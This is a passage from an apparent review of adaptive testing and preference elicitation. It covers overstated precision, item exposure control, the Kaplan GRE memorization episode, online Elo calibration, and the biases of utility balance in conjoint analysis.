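The theorem in its simplest form assumes independent draws. When the procedure picks the questions, the real spread can exceed the reported one for a further reason, which the fixed-slope logistic model shows clearly. As the previous section explained, a procedure that always asks at its current estimate of the 50% point can find the true point even with a wrong slope. If a is the assumed slope, r is the true slope divided by the assumed one, and positions are measured from the true 50% point, then after n answers the estimate is approximately

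θₙ = (1 − r) · x̄ + (4/a) · ε̄

Here x̄ is the average position of the questions and ε̄ is the average chance deviation in the answers. If an experimenter could place every question at the true 50% point, x̄ would be zero and the reported variance, 4/(a²n), would be correct whatever slope the model assumed. But an adaptive procedure places its questions at its past estimates, which contain the earlier chance deviations. If the assumed slope is too steep, these deviations enter the estimate a second time with the same sign. The actual variance is 1/(2r − 1) times the reported variance, as long as r is above one half.

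| True slope divided by assumed slope | Actual variance divided by reported variance | How often a "95%" interval contains the true 50% point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 95% |
| 0.75 | 2 | 83% |
| 0.6 | 5 | 62% |
| 0.5 or less | grows without limit | falls toward 0% |

These are long-run values. They are a second reason to err toward a shallow assumed slope, because the procedure then understates its precision instead of overstating it.

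### Answers that depend on one another

Dependent answers also make the procedure report too much certainty, because it counts each one as separate evidence. If a person says "yes" to question A and then repeats the answer twice from memory, the three answers provide only as much evidence as one. The odds of H should be 9 to 1, but the procedure reports 729 to 1.

Perception experiments have a milder version of the problem. Schütt, Harmeling and colleagues (2016), in *Painfree and accurate Bayesian estimation of psychometric functions for (potentially) overdispersed data*, modeled an observer whose chance of success is constant within a block of trials but drifts from block to block. With N trials in a block, the variance of the proportion correct is

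1 + (N − 1) · η²

times what independent answers would give, where η runs from 0 (no drift) to 1. At η = 0.2 and 50 trials per block, the factor is 2.96, so the usual standard error for that proportion is too small by a factor of 1.7. However long the block, it can never be worth more than 1/η² = 25 independent answers, yet the standard analysis credits every trial in full.

This is why longer sessions do not help. Fründ, Haenel and Wichmann (2011), in *Inference for psychometric functions in the presence of nonstationary behavior*, found that unstable behavior made confidence intervals too narrow and that collecting more trials did not fix this. Schütt and colleagues got the same result with simulated observers whose answers depended on each other in other ways. One observer's threshold drifted slowly, as it might with changing attention, and another's fell after each correct answer and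 rose after each error. The standard intervals got worse as the number of trials grew.

Dependence does not always have this effect. A third simulated observer favored whichever of two intervals had held the target on the previous trial. This preference only flattened the psychometric function, and the answers varied no more than the standard model allows. In real contrast-detection and discrimination data, Schütt and colleagues estimated η at around 0.2 for a few data sets and never above 0.35.

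Still, responses usually depend to some extent on earlier trials, even among trained observers. *Quantifying the effect of intertrial dependence on perceptual decisions* (Fründ, Wichmann and Macke, 2014) analyzed 187,051 trials from 22 people in four experiments, all of which had passed the usual checks. Earlier stimuli and responses significantly influenced the responses of 19 of the 22 people. On difficult trials, they accounted for an average of 13.7% of the variation in what the model treats as the basis of the decision, and for 48.2% in one observer. Adaptive methods run mostly difficult trials, because those are the ones near threshold.

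Allowing for the dependence between trials lowered the estimated thresholds by only 3% on average, which Fründ and colleagues consider negligible for most purposes. They explain this with a simplified model, in which a small influence of past trials reduces the slope only in proportion to the square of that influence. A researcher who checks whether the estimate changes may therefore conclude that dependence is harmless, when the standard error is what needs checking.

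According to work by Yen, summarized in *Item Selection Methods for Computer Adaptive Testing With Passages*, test designers who treat exam questions about the same reading passage as independent overstate the precision of the scores. They also get biased estimates of each question's discrimination, meaning how well it separates stronger from weaker test takers. These biased estimates affect which questions an adaptive exam chooses.

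### Capitalization on chance

Some of the discrimination estimates from a calibration study are too high by chance. A fixed test includes items with overestimates and items with underestimates, but an adaptive exam tends to pick the overestimated ones because information rises with the square of the discrimination. This tendency is called capitalization on chance.

Suppose every question in a pool has a true discrimination of 1, and the estimates are unbiased with a standard error of 0.25. A question whose difficulty matches the examinee's ability provides 0.25 units of information. If the exam picked questions at random, it would overstate their information by about 6% on average. If it instead picks the question with the highest estimated discrimination from ten matching questions each time, the average estimate for the chosen questions is 1.38 and the apparent information is 0.48 units,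 nearly twice the real amount. This happens even when the examinee does nothing unusual, because picking the highest estimate favors questions whose discrimination was overestimated.

The highest estimates also tend to be the least certain. In an adaptive questionnaire on health-related quality of life, *Item usage in a multidimensional computerized adaptive test (MCAT)* found a correlation of 0.82 between the questions' estimated discriminations and the standard errors of those estimates. However, lowering the highest estimates by one or two standard errors would hardly have changed the ranking, so the procedure would still have favored the same questions in that pool.

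Overestimated discrimination can distort the score as well as its standard error. When the model's curve is too steep, a smaller gap between ability and difficulty gives the same success rate. Suppose an examinee with ability 3 answers questions of difficulty 1.5 that have a true discrimination of 1 and an estimated one of 1.4. The examinee gets 82% right, and the model places the ability 1.07 units above the questions instead of 1.5, so the estimate is 0.43 too low. This error is small near the middle of the scale, where the exam has plenty of questions close to the examinee's ability, and larger at the extremes, where it runs out of them.

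#### Carrying the uncertainty through

Fink and colleagues measured these errors in simulations with a pool of 300 questions. They calibrated the pool with 100, 300 or 500 answers per question and gave adaptive exams of 20, 30 or 40 questions to 1,000 simulated examinees at each of 13 ability levels. Without correction, the bias reached 40% of a standard deviation of ability, and it was largest with the smallest calibration sample and at the extremes of ability. Doubling the length of the exam made little difference.

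They compared three corrections. The simplest calculates how much bias the calibration error should cause and subtracts it from the ability estimate. The second also changes the selection rule, averaging a question's information over many plausible values of its parameters and of the examinee's ability. In the fully Bayesian version, the calibration study stores 10,000 plausible sets of parameters for each question, and the exam averages over them when interpreting each answer and choosing the next question. The corrections reduced the worst-case bias by 33%, 69% and 84% respectively. With 300 or more calibration answers per question, the Bayesian estimates were almost unbiased, while the other two corrections helped little except for examinees far from average. The Bayesian calculation took less than half a second per question.

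The Bayesian exams also used a different calibration method, one designed for small samples, so some of the improvement may come from better question parameters rather than from carrying the uncertainty through. Fink and colleagues judged the methods by bias and mean squared error, and did not test whether the reported standard errors matched the real ones. They cite earlier work for the finding that ignoring calibration error makes standard errors too small. All their simulated answers followed the two-parameter curve, so the results concern errors in the curve's parameter values, not errors in its shape.

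### Stopping too soon

Overstated precision does more harm when the procedure uses it to decide when to stop. Suppose an exam ends once the standard error reaches 0.30, which takes 11.1 units of information. With the pool described above, where the exam picks whichever of ten questions looks most informative and each pick appears to provide 0.48 units, it stops after 23 questions but needs 45 to reach that precision. The reported standard error is 0.30, but the true one is about 0.42. A fixed-length exam would also overstate its precision, but it would still ask all the questions its designers had planned.

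A person who answers by tossing a coin is the extreme case. Suppose the procedure asks only question A and stops when one type reaches 99%, which happens when one answer is ahead by three. A person who really is type L or H reaches that lead after 3.7 answers on average, and the procedure then picks the wrong type about once in 730 sessions. The coin tosser always reaches it eventually, after nine answers on average. Stopping at a preset certainty is harmless when the model is correct, because the stopping rule, like query selection, cancels out of Bayes' rule. But the model is wrong about the coin tosser, so the procedure keeps asking until chance puts one answer three ahead, then reports 99% certainty.

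Patton and others found in 2013 that small calibration samples inflated the apparent information in ability tests and ended them early, according to *The Impact of Item Calibration Error on Variable-Length Cognitive Diagnostic Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2020). Sun and colleagues instead studied a test that diagnoses which of five skills a person has mastered. It stops when one of the 32 possible combinations of mastered skills reaches a set probability (0.7 or 0.8), or after 30 questions. They added random errors to the question parameters and simulated 2,000 examinees at a time.

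In one common model, people answer a question correctly, except for slips, if they have all the skills it requires, and otherwise they can only guess. When errors in the slip and guess rates had a standard deviation of 0.1, good questions appeared to carry about five times their real information. With a standard deviation of 0.3, poor questions appeared to carry 45 times their real information. The exams became shorter and classified fewer people correctly. Requiring a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.7 improved accuracy when the parameters were exact, but this benefit tended to shrink as the errors grew, because the errors inflated the probability.

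The larger errors are probably unrealistic for good questions, since Sun and colleagues estimated the standard deviation at below 0.1 in a pilot study. The choice of model also mattered a great deal. In a model where each skill adds separately to the log-odds of a correct answer, the apparent information stayed within about 10% of the true value and the exams kept their proper length. Sun and colleagues' earlier sources attribute this to the additive form. However, the comparison may overstate the additive model's advantage, because an error of 0.1 in log-odds is much smaller than an error of 0.1 in a probability.

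### Exams that tolerate misfit

Other simulations suggest that exam scores can remain accurate despite considerable misfit. *CAT and Item Misfit*, a conference poster from April 2026, combined a systematic review with simulations in which some questions did not follow the assumed curve. Ability estimates stayed stable, and the exams still classified people accurately. Repeatedly removing the worst-fitting questions had little effect on the typical error. The poster attributes these results to a well-calibrated pool and to accounting for how ability is distributed in the population. In the simulations by Fink and colleagues, the pools with 100 calibration answers per question were hardly well calibrated.

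DeMars's 2022 simulations also found little harm from misfit, in a harder test. They made questions fit poorly near the point where they would otherwise be most informative, which is where an adaptive exam would use them. The real spread of the scores barely changed for most abilities and exam lengths. But when 30% of the questions fit poorly, the standard errors calculated from the model tended to be too small for examinees of higher ability.

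## What goes wrong when a few questions are used too often?

The errors described so far arise within one person's session. But an exam uses the same bank of questions for thousands of people, and a rule that always picks the most informative question gives many of them the same questions.

Suppose two questions have the same difficulty, but one has a discrimination of 1.2 and the other 1. The second question provides more information only for people whose ability is more than 2.2 units from that difficulty, and the bank almost certainly has a better question for them than either of these. A small difference in discrimination therefore decides the choice for nearly everyone, and the exam asks the weaker question only after it has used up the stronger ones. The first few questions are the most predictable, because if everyone starts from the same ability estimate, everyone gets the same first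 question.

Eggen (2001), in *Overexposure and underexposure of items in computerized adaptive testing*, simulated a Dutch mathematics exam with a bank of 680 questions. Choosing by maximum information used only 226 of them, and one question appeared in 68% of exams. About 100 of the unused questions were too hard for this exam. Choosing at random spread the use evenly, but it needed 33.7 questions per exam instead of 27.6 and made 91% of pass-or-fail decisions correctly instead of 95%. Use is also concentrated in operational exams, where 15% to 20% of the bank commonly supplies more than half of the questions people receive, according to Wainer (2000), in *CATs*.

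### Exposure and overlap

The *exposure rate* of a question is the share of test-takers who receive it. *Test overlap* is the share of questions that two test-takers have in common, averaged over all pairs. Chen, Ankenmann and Spray (1999), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Item Exposure Rate and Test Overlap Rate*, derived one from the other. Pick a question at random from one person's exam of k questions. It is question i with probability rᵢ/k, where rᵢ is that question's exposure rate, and a second person also receives it with probability rᵢ. With many test-takers, therefore,

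overlap ≈ Σ rᵢ² / k

The exposure rates always add up to k and overlap depends on their squares, so overlap is lowest when all the rates are equal and rises sharply when a few questions are heavily used. For example, an exam might draw 20 questions from a bank of 400. If all the questions are used equally, every exposure rate is 5% and the overlap is also 5%. If 50 questions fill 80% of the slots, those 50 each have an exposure rate of 32%, the other 350 each have a rate of 1.1%, and the overlap is 26%.

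| Bank of 400, exam of 20 | Equal use | 50 questions fill 80% of the slots |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 5% | 26% |
| Questions an examinee recognizes after learning one earlier exam | 1 | 5 |
| The same, after learning five earlier exams | 4.5 | 14 |

The last row assumes perfect memory and ignores differences in ability. The five earlier exams contain only about 62 different questions under concentrated use, compared with 90 under equal use, so the examinee has fewer questions to memorize and gains more from memorizing them.

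A bigger bank doesn't help much if the selection rule stays the same. Chen and colleagues cite simulations of a 30-question exam in which doubling the bank from 360 to 720 questions reduced the overlap only from 37% to 34%. Wainer (2000) concluded in *Rescuing Computerized Testing by Breaking Zipf's Law* that a linear gain in security required an exponentially larger bank with the exposure controls of the time.

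### A leaked question no longer fits the model

Someone who has already seen a question will probably answer it correctly whatever their ability. If they get hard questions right this way but miss easier ones they haven't seen, no single ability value describes them, so the model is misspecified for them. The same thing happens when test material enters an AI system's training data.

Adaptive selection increases the effect of recognized questions on the score. Suppose an examinee recognizes 26% of the questions, whatever their difficulty, and all discriminations are 1. On a fixed test with every question at the examinee's level, the success rate would be 63% instead of 50%, and the ability estimate would be 0.53 too high. An adaptive exam gives harder questions after the extra correct answers, but the examinee recognizes 26% of those too. In a long exam, the estimate settles where the examinee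 gets half of all the questions right, which is 0.73 too high. An examinee who recognizes 14 questions in 20 would get more than half right even if they missed all the others, so the estimate would keep rising until the exam reached questions that earlier test-takers hadn't seen.

Leaks can also hurt honest examinees. Suppose a quarter of examinees already know the answer to a leaked question that examinees whose ability matches its difficulty would normally get right half the time. Then 62.5% of examinees at that level will answer it correctly. An organization that re-estimates the question's difficulty from these answers will set it about 0.5 too low, and honest examinees will then get too little credit for a correct answer and too large a penalty for a mistake.

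### How Kaplan memorized the GRE

ETS began giving its adaptive GRE in November 1993 and offered it continuously, on the theory that no two people would receive the same questions. The fullest account of what followed comes from the judge in a later lawsuit, *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd.* (Motz, 1997). In May 1994 ETS assured a New York State Senate committee that the exam was secure because it used many pools of questions at once. In fact, ETS used one pool until the end of September, then replaced it with a second.

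Kaplan, a test-preparation company, sent 22 employees to take the computerized exam in the second half of 1994. The first few went to get a feel for the test. Three who went between late October and mid-November reported many of the same questions, and Kaplan then sent fifteen more from different parts of the country. Kaplan compiled a list of about 200 questions from what the employees remembered and gave it to ETS in December. Kaplan said the list contained 70% to 80% of the exam's questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994).

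ETS suspended the adaptive exam for the last week of December, offered it on fewer days in 1995 and began to rotate its question pools. It also sued Kaplan for copyright infringement. Kaplan agreed in January 1998 to pay $150,000 and not to memorize and reproduce ETS questions again, according to *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions* (Viadero, 1998).

The episode shows what an organized group could do, though Kaplan had a commercial interest in making it look easy. Kaplan's GRE director told the press that its employees had done nothing a normal student couldn't do, but Motz thought such statements understated how organized the effort had been. ETS's president, Nancy Cole, said at the time that there was no evidence of compromised results, but she later admitted in a deposition that "one or two good memorizers could have given a substantial advantage"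 to a later test-taker. FairTest's *ETS and Test Cheating* quotes this admission, along with an ETS test designer's earlier warning that no amount of exposure control could stop an organized group from memorizing and sharing the questions.

### Capping exposure

The best-known form of exposure control is a method that Sympson and Hetter proposed in 1985. It gives each question a control value between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the exam really asks the question once the selection rule has picked it. If the exam skips the question, it considers the next best one. Eggen describes how to find the control values before the exam goes live:

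1. Choose a maximum exposure rate, such as 25%, and set every control value to 1.
2. Simulate about 1,000 exams, and record how often the rule picks each question and how often the exam asks it.
3. If the rule picks a question more often than the maximum, set its control value to the maximum divided by that rate. Set the others to 1.
4. Check that enough questions have a value of 1 to fill the longest possible exam, and raise the highest of the other values to 1 if there are too few.
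5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the highest exposure rate is close to the maximum.

A question that the rule picks in 68% of exams would get a control value of 0.37 in the first round. One round isn't enough, because each time a question is skipped, the exam uses another question instead, which may then be used more often than the maximum allows.

In Eggen's simulations, a 25% cap raised the average exam length only slightly, from 27.6 to 28.4 questions, and left the share of correct decisions practically unchanged. In a simulated 20-question exam that Chen and colleagues report, a 20% cap reduced the overlap from 26% to just under 10%. A later method by van der Linden and Veldkamp, in *Constraining Item Exposure in Computerized Adaptive Testing with Shadow Tests*, adjusts the probabilities during live testing, so it needs no advance simulations. With questions from the Law School Admission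 Test, it kept exposure rates within their limits and had a negligible effect on the error of the ability estimates.

Even when the average overlap is low, some pairs of exams can share many more questions. In the simulations of 30-question exams drawn from a pool of 360, Sympson and Hetter's method reduced the average overlap to 10%, but some pairs still shared 60% of their questions. This is probably because people of similar ability receive similar questions, and the method caps only a question's average exposure across everyone. A version that limits exposure separately at each ability level lowered the highest overlap to 33%. Overlap between people of similar ability matters for cheating if friends who share questions tend to be close in ability.

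The cap also does little for neglected questions. With a 35% cap, 63% of Eggen's bank still went unused.

### Saving the best questions for last

Chang and Ying (1999), in *a-stratified multistage computerized adaptive testing*, proposed a method that forces the exam to use the whole range of discriminations. The test designer sorts the bank by discrimination, divides it into layers (strata) and decides how many questions the exam will take from each. The exam starts in the layer with the lowest discriminations and moves up. Within a layer, it picks the question whose difficulty is closest to the current ability estimate, regardless of discrimination. Saving the highly discriminating questions for last should also help examinees recover from a bad start.

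The method works poorly when harder questions are also more discriminating, as they often are, because the early layers then contain too few hard questions. A refinement first groups questions of similar difficulty. It then puts the least discriminating question of each group into the first layer, the next into the second, and so on, so every layer covers the full range of difficulties.

*Maximum information stratification method for controlling item exposure in computerized adaptive testing* (Barrada, Mazuela and Olea) compared the original and refined methods on simulated banks of 250 questions. Each exam took six questions from each of five layers, so the lowest possible overlap was 12%. When difficulty and discrimination were correlated, the results imply an overlap of about 19% for the original method and 14% for the refined one. The refined method also had a slightly smaller typical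 error in its ability estimates, 0.291 against 0.302.

Barrada and colleagues didn't include selection by maximum information, so their figures don't show how much precision stratification loses, but a rough calculation gives some idea. Discriminations in their banks averaged 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.25. An exam that could always use the most discriminating of ten well-matched questions would collect about 1.7 times as much information as one that used all discriminations equally. The stratified exam's standard error would then be about 30% larger. The actual loss should be smaller, because the ability estimate early in an exam is too rough for highly discriminating questions to provide that much information. Still, Gu, Ling and Qu (2019), in *A Modified a-Stratified Method for Computerized Adaptive Testing*, note that stratification can reduce precision by using too few highly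 discriminating questions late in the exam. They recover some of the lost precision by taking more questions from the upper layers.

### Questions the exam hardly ever asks

Heavy use of a few questions also leaves the difficulty of the others poorly measured. In the bank of 400, after 10,000 exams each popular question would have 3,200 answers and each of the others about 114. If the answers come from people whose ability is known and matches the question's difficulty, the standard error of the estimated difficulty would be 0.04 for a popular question and 0.19 for any other.

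Selection also affects which errors persist. The exam selects questions with overestimated discrimination more often, which brings in answers that could reveal the mistake. If the calibration study underestimates a question's discrimination, the exam rarely selects that question, so few new answers arrive and the error stays in the question bank.

One remedy is to make the selection rule partly random. In the progressive method, which Revuelta and Ponsoda proposed in 1998, each unused question gets a score that combines a random number with its information, and the weight shifts from the random number to the information as the exam goes on. In Eggen's simulations, this raised the number of questions in use from 226 to 591 and lengthened the average exam only from 27.6 to 28.0 questions. It didn't prevent overuse, since one question still appeared in 56% of exams. Eggen chose to combine a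 milder version with a 35% cap, which used 543 questions and added less than one question per exam.

#### When the exam calibrates its own questions

The problem is most serious when a system starts with no calibrated questions and must learn their difficulty from the same answers it uses to measure people. Some online learning systems do this with the Elo method from chess, treating each answer as a game between the person and the question. If p is the predicted chance of a correct answer and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the person's ability estimate rises by K(y − p) and the question's difficulty estimate falls by a similar amount. The step size K differs for people and questions, and shrinks as answers accumulate.

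Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A multidimensional Elo method for online item calibration*, simulated such a system with 180 questions and three abilities. Every difficulty estimate started at zero. They fixed the total at 36,000 answers, an average of 200 per question, and divided them among 300 to 600 people. Each person first received randomly chosen questions and then adaptive ones, each picked because its predicted success rate was closest to 50%. They used two question banks, one in which every question measured a single ability and one in which half the questions measured two. The table shows the typical error in estimated difficulty. For comparison, the true difficulties have a standard deviation of about 1.

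| Share of questions chosen adaptively | Every question measures one ability | Half the questions measure two |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0.20–0.21 |
| One third | 0.19–0.20 | 0.19 |
| Half | 0.20–0.22 | 0.19 |
| Two thirds | 0.22–0.26 | 0.19 |
| All | 0.42–0.56 | 0.20–0.23 |

In the first bank, fully adaptive selection more than doubled the error. It also measured people's ability less accurately than random questions did, with a typical error of 0.48 instead of 0.37 when each person answered 120 questions. Between 12% and 16% of the questions received fewer than 100 answers, and rarely asked questions tended to have the largest errors.

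Scarce answers can't fully explain the errors, because the system systematically rated easy questions as easier than they were and hard questions as harder. A likely reason is that questions perfectly matched to people's abilities provide no evidence about the scale. Suppose the system exaggerates every ability and difficulty by the same factor. People and questions that match on the exaggerated scale also match on the true one, so the success rate is still the predicted 50%, and nothing corrects the exaggeration. Randomly chosen questions would expose it, because some strong people would receive easy questions and miss more of them than the system expected.

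The harm came from using unreliable estimates to choose the questions that were supposed to improve those estimates. The model's formula wasn't at fault, because the simulated people answered exactly according to it. The second bank was much less vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues explain that the sum of two abilities varies more from person to person than a single ability does, so the very easy and very hard questions suit more people.

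These simulations did not limit how often a question could be used and included no previously calibrated questions, so they describe a new system better than an established exam. In the first question bank, choosing the first third of each person's questions at random prevented most of the damage. Choosing the first half at random kept the difficulty error within about 15% of its level under fully random selection.

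## Is adaptive questioning better than random questioning for measuring preferences?

A researcher can check an estimated preference only against the person's other choices, whereas an examiner knows the right answer to every question and a vision scientist knows which display held the target. Those choices may shift during the session, because people often work out what they want while they answer questions about an unfamiliar subject. Their answers can also depend on the options they saw before and on considerations that the researcher's utility formula leaves out.

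*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) collects evidence of these problems in moral judgments, which some developers want to build into decision software. In one study, participants made 60 decisions a day for ten days about which of two patients should receive a kidney. The weight many of them gave to attributes such as life expectancy and dependents varied considerably from day to day. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session. On some of these pairs, participants departed from their own usual answer 10% to 18% of the time, and harder pairs seemed to produce more inconsistency.

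Designers of preference studies already guard against order effects. *Form + Function* (2019) describes an adaptive questionnaire in which people judge a car's shape and then consider buying the same car at a stated price and fuel economy. The questionnaire switches the order of the two tasks from round to round because people might stick to their first answer. Randomizing the order of questions partly averages out such effects across people. But in an adaptive procedure, everyone usually gets the same first question, so any effect it has applies to everyone. People who answer differently then see different sequences, so researchers can't easily tell whether later answers differ because of the sequence or because of people's preferences.

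### Simulated people who break the rules

Keswani and colleagues used simulated people to test how much these problems matter. In the basic version, each option had 3 to 15 attributes, scored from 1 to 10, and its utility was a weighted sum of the scores. Each person had their own weights, drawn at random between −1 and 1. A session had 5 to 50 comparisons, and each setting had 50 simulated people.

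The researchers chose the comparisons at random, with a near-tie method that picked the pair the current model rated closest to equal, or with an information-based method that picked the pair with the highest expected information gain. In all three cases, the same linear classifier then estimated the weights, so any difference in accuracy came from the choice of comparisons. Accuracy was the share of 1,000 further comparisons that the estimated weights predicted correctly.

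| Simulated person | Adaptive selection compared with random |
|---|---|
| Fixed weights, no noise | Both adaptive methods better throughout |
| Changes preferences, 5 attributes | Information-based method often ahead again within 10 to 20 comparisons |
| Changes preferences after 20 or 30 comparisons, 10 attributes | Both methods often equal or worse |
| Uses a decision tree, few attributes | Both methods equal or worse |
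| Uses a decision tree, many attributes | Information-based method slightly better after 30 comparisons |
| A few attributes interact | Both methods better after 30 comparisons |
| Uses attributes the model lacks | Advantage shrinks as more are missing |
| Noise in the answers | Information-based method better even with much noise, near-tie method only with little |
| Noise in the weights | About equal at almost every noise level |

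#### People who change their minds

Some simulated people simplified their preferences partway through and kept only their most important attribute. Others did the reverse or switched to entirely new weights. Complete switches were the hardest to recover from. When people kept their four most important attributes, both adaptive methods recovered well and continued to outperform random selection.

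All three methods kept using answers from before the change, so the change also hurt random selection. It may hurt adaptive selection more because adaptive selection favors near-ties. Suppose a person who weighs ten attributes starts considering only the most important one. By a rough calculation, about two thirds of their old answers to random comparisons still agree with their new preferences, but only about half of their old answers to near-ties do, which is no better than chance. Adaptive selection also chooses each new question using a model fitted to these outdated answers.

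Keswani and colleagues suggest discarding the early answers or giving more weight to recent ones. Both require some idea of when preferences settle, and discarding answers loses some of the efficiency that makes adaptive selection attractive.

#### People who don't follow the formula

A person who uses a decision tree might favor patients under 50 but otherwise ignore age. Attributes can also interact, so that dependents might count for more when the patient is young. A weighted sum can't represent either pattern, and it can't include an attribute that the researcher never recorded.

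In most of these settings, the wrong formula reduced or removed the advantage of adaptive selection without making it clearly worse than random. This is milder than the lasting harm that Sloman and colleagues found with simulated gamblers. Session length may explain part of the difference. Sloman and colleagues used 100 choices to estimate one parameter, while these sessions used at most 50 to estimate up to 15 weights, so much of the error probably still came from having too few answers per weight. In the earlier example of a straight line fitted to a curve, the efficient design also did better at first and worse only later.

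#### Two kinds of noise

Under response noise, the simulated person adds a random error with standard deviation σ to the difference in utility, which mostly affects close comparisons. Under preference noise, the person draws new weights for every comparison, each with variance σ²/d around its usual value, where d is the number of attributes. The information-based method overtook random selection after as few as 20 comparisons with response noise at σ = 2, but had almost no advantage with preference noise.

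One likely reason is that asking about very different options helps only against response noise. Under preference noise, the weights vary, so the error grows with the differences between the options. Part of the contrast may also come from the amount of noise, because the same σ produces different amounts in the two cases. With five attributes and σ = 1, response noise reverses roughly 6% of answers to random comparisons, and preference noise reverses roughly 21%.

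### The dispute over near-ties

Market researchers have long used the near-tie method, which they call utility balance. *Form + Function* describes it as using current knowledge to choose the questions whose predicted answers are most uncertain. Utility balance is central to Adaptive Conjoint Analysis, a commercial method for estimating how much buyers value each feature of a product. The software shows the buyer two versions of the product with nearly equal estimated utility and asks which is better and by how much.

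Hauser and Toubia (2005) argued in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* that this rule biases the estimates, and they showed why using a laptop bag with two features. Suppose a handle is worth 30 points to a buyer and a logo is worth 20. Each answer contains a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10.

1. The procedure asks the buyer to compare a bag that has only the handle with one that has only the logo. Without error, the answer would be 10 points in favor of the handle.
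2. It then asks for the value of whichever feature now seems to be worth less, because that question looks closer to a tie.
3. It calculates the value of the other feature from the two answers.

In 84% of sessions, the logo seems to be worth less than the handle. The procedure then measures the logo directly and adds the first answer to get the handle's value. Because this group leaves out the sessions where the first error strongly favored the logo, the handle's estimate is too high on average. In the other 16%, the first error makes the logo look more valuable than the handle, and the logo's estimate is too high. Averaged over all sessions, each feature's estimate is 2.4 points too high, which is 8% of the handle's value and 12% of the logo's.

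Hauser and Toubia compare this bias to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. Similarly, the two products that look closest in value usually differ by more than they appear to. They simulated 1,000 buyers with identical preferences, who each answered 20 adaptive questions about a product with ten features. The estimated values of the features were 11% to 18% too high, with the largest percentage errors for the least valued features. The bias disappeared when they kept the same questions but drew new errors for the answers, which shows that it came from the link between early errors and later questions.

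Utility balance also made the estimates about 26.5% less efficient than those from a fixed, balanced set of questions. If every pair is nearly tied, the answers are all close to zero and provide little information about how large the values are overall. For the same reason, exam questions perfectly matched to each person's ability leave the scale uncertain.

The evidence from real buyers is less clear. In an earlier study of laptop bags, 80 people answered adaptive questions and 88 answered fixed ones. The estimated values were 42% larger on average in the adaptive group, but the two groups may have had different preferences, and the adaptive questions may have changed how people used the answer scale.

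These problems concern questions that ask how much better one product is than another. If the question asks only which product the buyer prefers, the answer to a lopsided comparison is predictable, so near-ties are more informative. Hauser and Toubia tested one adaptive method for such choices and found no significant bias of this kind and no loss of efficiency. In *Eliciting Consumer Preferences Using Robust Adaptive Choice Questionnaires*, Abernethy, Evgeniou and colleagues designed adaptive choice questions to withstand errors in the answers. Their questionnaires outperformed the other methods tested in simulations and in an online experiment with 500 participants.

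#### The reply from likelihood

In *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing* (2007), Liu, Otter and Allenby replied that the bias need not concern an analyst whose method follows the likelihood principle. This principle holds that all the evidence in the data about the parameters lies in the likelihood, the probability of the recorded answers at each parameter value. The terms for question selection cancel, so a Bayesian analysis can ignore how the procedure chose its questions.

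Both sides can be right because, as with staircases, estimates can be biased over many sessions even though the selection terms cancel within each one. The choice of analysis also matters when researchers pool people with different tastes. Suppose buyers value the handle and the logo at anything from 10 to 50 points each, with every value equally likely. Even if nobody makes errors, the second question is always about the feature that the buyer values less. The answers to it average 23.3, although both features are worth 30 on average, so an analyst who looks only at these answers will underestimate both features. But each buyer's first answer gives the difference between the two values, so an analyst who uses both answers can recover both values exactly.

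The cancellation therefore requires the analysis to include every answer that influenced the choice of questions. Adaptive Conjoint Analysis also uses people's initial ratings of the features to choose the pairs, so the cancellation is not guaranteed if the analysis drops these ratings. This may be one reason Hauser and Toubia still found estimates that were too low when they used a Bayesian method that pools information across buyers.

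#### The same reply with a wrong model

The likelihood principle doesn't help if the likelihood describes the person wrongly. Suppose someone choosing between kidney patients values each dependent at 5 points, each of the first ten extra years of life at 1 point, and each further year at a quarter of a point. The model assumes all years count equally and estimates how many years one dependent is worth.

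Suppose a person is undecided between a patient with one extra dependent and a patient with 5 extra years of life, and also between a patient with three extra dependents and a patient with 30 extra years. The exchange rate is 5 years per dependent in the first case and 10 in the second. In the logistic choice model, a near-tie that involves three dependents provides nine times as much information about the exchange rate as a near-tie that involves one. If three is the largest difference available, a procedure that maximizes information keeps asking about three dependents and estimates the rate at 10 years per dependent.

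It then predicts that the person would choose a patient with one extra dependent over a patient with eight extra years. The person would actually choose the patient with eight extra years, because those years are worth 8 points and a dependent only 5. The analysis used every answer and correctly ignored the selection terms, but the rate it found is twice the true rate for small differences. Random comparisons would include both small and large differences, and would give a rate between the two.

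### Tests with real participants

Economists have used adaptive questions to measure attitudes to risk and delay. In *Dynamic Experiments for Estimating Preferences*, Toubia, Johnson and colleagues (2013) compared their adaptive method with price lists, a standard technique in which people go down a list of choices and mark where they switch from one option to the other. They recruited participants online and randomly assigned each to one method. To test the methods, they also asked participants what they would pay for eight gambles, or which sums of money at different dates they valued equally. These questions came before the main ones so that neither method could influence the answers.

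For risk, answers to 16 adaptive questions predicted what people would pay significantly better than answers to the price lists did, and the two methods took about the same time. For delay, answers to 20 adaptive questions predicted equally well and took significantly less time to collect than the price lists, which required 75 choices. This is good evidence that the adaptive method saves effort, but the better predictions for risk may come from how the answers were analyzed. In the risk comparison, Toubia and colleagues calculated the price-list estimates directly from each person's switching points, but analyzed the adaptive answers with a statistical model that also used information from other participants. In the delay comparison, where the predictions were equally good, they applied the same kind of model to both sets of answers.

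*Loss Attitudes in the U.S. Population* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2018) came closer to a comparison with random questions. Its method, DOSE (Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation), chooses each question to maximize expected information gain. DOSE models people as valuing a gain of x dollars at x^ρ and a loss of x dollars at −λ·x^ρ. A person with λ above 1 is loss averse, meaning that losses weigh more than equal gains, and a person with λ below 1 is loss tolerant.

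One test of DOSE, an adaptive questioning method, used data from two earlier experiments in which 120 students each answered the same 140 questions. The test compared random orderings of each student's answers with orderings chosen by DOSE. After 20 questions, the DOSE estimates differed by about 12% from the estimates based on all 140 answers. With random orderings, the difference was 21% to 22%, and it took 45 to 55 questions to get as close as DOSE did with 20.

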